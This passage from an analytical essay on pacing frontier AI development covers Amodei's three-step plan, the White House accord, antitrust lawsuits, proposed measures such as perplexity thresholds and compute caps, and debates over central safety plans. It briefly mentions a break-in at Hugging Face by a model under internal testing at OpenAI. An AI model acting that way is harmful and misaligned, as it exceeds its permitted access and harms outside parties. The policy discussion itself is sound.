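His plan begins with embedded evaluators, independent experts with roughly the same access as employees, who check whether a company keeps its promises and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Starting with evaluators makes sense because a promise to slow down reassures a rival only if somebody can check it. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments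 would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed the same day. Altman said OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding abilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which came from a model that OpenAI was testing internally.

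Others were less welcoming. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because nobody buys a dangerous product. That argument holds when the danger falls on the buyer, which Hugging Face was not. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that *China Daily* described the proposed agreement as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Amodei had left himself open to this criticism, because his essay also treated holding China back as a goal.

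The president nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the industry on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI agreed to maintain internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It includes Meta, which had not joined the call of September 12, but it sets no limit on the pace of development. It would mainly help with pacing if the companies later agreed on a limit, because the outside auditors could then check compliance.

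### What competition law allows

The strongest legal obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. They claim that the public exchange of September 12 was part of an illegal agreement that will make their subscriptions worth less. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" but not to a company that decides on its own to slow down.

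A six-week delay may be lawful if one company chooses it alone but unlawful if two companies agree on it. Competition law thus discourages joint decisions, the usual remedy for unilateral action. It has good reason to do so in ordinary markets, where companies that agree to produce less usually want to charge more.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ban reaches. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a pact to restrict output or slow innovation, and that a statute on joint research gives only partial protection. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports other opinions. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down, because competition economists look at output before motives. He thinks they could have agreed on safety procedures and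 let any delay follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law protects restraints that serve a legitimate joint project.

Whether competitors can legally cooperate may depend on what they agree to. European carmakers worked together on technology for cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. An agreement that every AI laboratory will run at least a certain set of tests looks quite different from an agreement that none will run more than that set. An agreement to limit the speed of development falls somewhere in between, because it holds back the product to allow time for the tests.

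AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed the request with that phrase, business slang for building barriers against competitors. David Sacks called it a pretext for a cartel. The suspicion has some basis, since a limit on frontier AI could protect the companies already at the frontier. But according to Huamani, Amodei asked only that the government enable the companies' talks, even if it didn't take part in them. Altman said that OpenAI could start without an exemption.

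Companies have two ways around the problem. First, each can announce what it will do and invite others to match it, since American law generally doesn't treat similar conduct as a conspiracy unless the companies agreed to it. The subscribers' suit will test how far public invitations can go before they count as an agreement. Second, companies can lobby together for a law that binds them all. American courts generally allow competitors to do this, and obeying a statute is not a conspiracy.

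### From promises to measures

By December the leading companies had tried both. On November 30, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. It had also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei's reason, which was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had forced the delay, and smaller experiments continued. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the announcement, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A company that rich can bear a six-week delay more easily than a struggling one, so its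 decision is weak evidence of what poorer rivals would do.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a record-setting model before using it to improve the next one. Staff can use the model for safety and security research in the meantime. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants a law that makes the wait 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones and lets the regulator extend it.

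Such a wait matters more as AI development speeds up. Suppose a company can't start on its next model until the wait ends. If each model takes six months to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8% and a 90-day wait by about half. If AI cuts the work to one month, the 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by almost half and the 90-day wait makes it four times as long. However fast the work becomes, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations of models a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models.

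The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposed for American legislation. Companies would also have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, accept embedded evaluators, and submit to tests and audits by the government or bodies it licenses. The government could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities. He wants federal law to set a minimum that most state laws could exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but objects to the strategy behind them. He writes that Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, and that this also draws them into a race to superintelligence.

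OpenAI published its own proposal within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and for shared safeguards that companies must demonstrate before passing each capability threshold. They complained that they were making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Almost three months after the four executives agreed publicly, the second step of Amodei's plan had evidently not produced a common standard.

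As a yardstick they suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its perplexity over the two would be

(1/2 × 1/8)^(−1/2) = 4

This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI published how its models had improved on this measure, although the figures could help competitors. Rivals can compare their scores without revealing their methods. But the scores depend on the text used in the test and mostly reflect pretraining, so a company could pass a threshold unnoticed by improving its models in later training or giving them better tools. OpenAI accepts that other tests must be used alongside this one.

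Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would measure what goes into the models instead. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. A cap would then limit the share used to make models more capable. In their example, a company initially uses 64% of its computing power for such research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the most dangerous acceleration by about a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent disaster without a more durable agreement afterwards. The freed capacity could serve customers, which would reduce the financial loss and make the subscribers' complaint harder to sustain. The auditor's hardest job would be distinguishing capabilities research from safety research, because a method for making a model follow instructions often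 serves both.

### Is coordination easier than it looks?

Grace (2026) had already asked in April, in *An easy coordination problem?*, what makes an agreement so hard. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei were among the people who said they were trapped in an arms race. All four are rich and powerful, and some are famously good at strategy or persuasion. She thought that if they decided on a mutual pause, they could probably win over the others they needed and work out how to police it. She also questioned whether they would have any difficulty contacting China's leader.

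On September 12 those four men agreed in public, within a day, that the industry should pace itself, so Grace was right that agreement in principle was possible. Turning that agreement into limits has been much slower, for reasons her argument omits. The companies had no accepted measure of progress and no evaluators in place, and a lawsuit followed within the week. These are practical problems that nobody has shown to be unsolvable, and the companies began serious work on some of them only after the summer's incidents.

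The number of parties matters too, because an agreement that needs everybody's signature is a spoiler case, in which any one party can block it, like the treaty that needed five ratifications. If a pacing agreement is good (V = +1), at least one of four companies judging independently will wrongly refuse it about 50% of the time, and at least one of six about 65% of the time. Companies could avoid this with promises that take effect once enough others have matched them, as OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators. That would be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the last company to sign would still gain by staying out.

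ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common view that China's participation is indispensable because Chinese laboratories would otherwise overtake American ones that slowed down. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones through methods such as training on American models' outputs and copying proven techniques. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to follow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, make the same argument for starting with rules inside the United States and seeking an international agreement afterwards.

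If they are right, one government could bind most of the important companies, which is far easier than negotiating a treaty. The estimate depends on how much the followers borrow, and Kimi K3 succeeded at a simulated attack apparently without access to Mythos Preview, which suggests that they can do some of the work themselves. ChinaTalk also expects that limits on computing power would reduce the Americans' lead. A slowdown of a few months therefore looks safer on this argument than one of several years.

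### A central plan, and who would control it

Pacing does not address duplicated research or contradictory campaigns. Some people in the effective altruism movement would address both with a single public plan for AI safety, short enough for anyone to understand and constantly open to revision. They would ask whether each project, if it succeeded completely, would make AI safe. A perfect method for controlling AI systems, for example, would not be enough unless every developer used it, and supporters of a plan think too few people work on making that happen. A shared plan would reveal such gaps and any duplicated work. Supporters argue that even a bad plan would be useful because everyone could see its flaws.

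The main objection is that a plan can concentrate effort on a mistaken approach. In the earlier example of two uncertain methods, researchers did better by dividing themselves between them, and a plan that funders treat as official could discourage work on the unpopular one. A plan would also be hard to agree on and harder to keep up to date, and a detailed one might help people evade the controls it describes. Supporters answer that a plan can deliberately call for variety, which is true, but somebody then has to decide how much variety to allow.

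A public register of projects, with no approval needed, would capture much of the benefit with less risk. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. A register of safety research could tell teams what others are trying and, if researchers recorded their failures, which ideas have already failed. Researchers might still hesitate to reveal a good idea early, so funders would probably have to require registration.

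Any central body also raises concerns about power. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), written while he worked at OpenAI, Ngo called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its strategies tend to increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, favor like-minded people for jobs and grants, and try to keep research and model weights from the public. Outsiders can't verify their motives, so they judge the community by its effect on the balance of power and push back. Ngo's examples of this pushback include the movement for open-source AI and attacks on billionaire philanthropy.

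He warned especially against the belief that one's own group must ensure a good outcome. People who think this way try to control others who might spoil the plan, and when this provokes resistance, they seek more control. He recommended informing the public, building safeguards against concentrated power, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already share the community's fears.

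Events in the autumn of 2026 give Ngo's warning some support. Critics of the pacing proposal spoke of a cartel, a moat and a private club, and spent less time on whether the danger was real. But most of them had interests of their own, and Ngo noted that people already expect large companies to seek power. A later reviewer of his essay thought its advice mattered little, because any issue that becomes important in American politics now splits voters by party. They may both be right, since careful conduct can't prevent partisanship but can avoid giving opponents an argument. Amodei's insistence that companies stay liable and that states keep their powers, for example, is harder to call a moat than a request for an exemption from competition law.

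The table lists the remedies from least to most binding and rates each against the four costs. The ratings are judgments based on the cases above, and the last two rows describe proposals.

| Remedy | What holds people to it | One actor does what most think unwise | Duplicated work | Contradictory messages | Uncoordinated releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking peers in private | Nothing | Less likely, among those who ask | Some help, if peers know who is doing what | Little effect | Little effect |
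| Screening by separate journals | Each editor's judgment | Weak, since authors can go elsewhere | None | None | None |
| Sharing warnings and test results | Agreements between companies | Fewer honest mistakes | Some help, though repeated tests can be useful | Some help, if the results are public | Little effect |
| Government tests without power to block | Voluntary access | Fewer honest mistakes, but more shared ones | Some help | Common facts to argue over | A little time to prepare |
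| A short moratorium, as in 1974 | Reputation, and a common funder | Strong, while few can act | None | Some help, as the field gives one message | Strong, while it lasts |
| Pacing by matched promises | Evaluators and public embarrassment | Strong among those who join | None | Little effect | Strong, if rivals can verify it |
| A public register of research | Funders' conditions | Little effect | Strong | Little effect | None |
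| A law with power to stop training or release | Legal penalties | Strong within one country | None | Little effect | Strong within one country |
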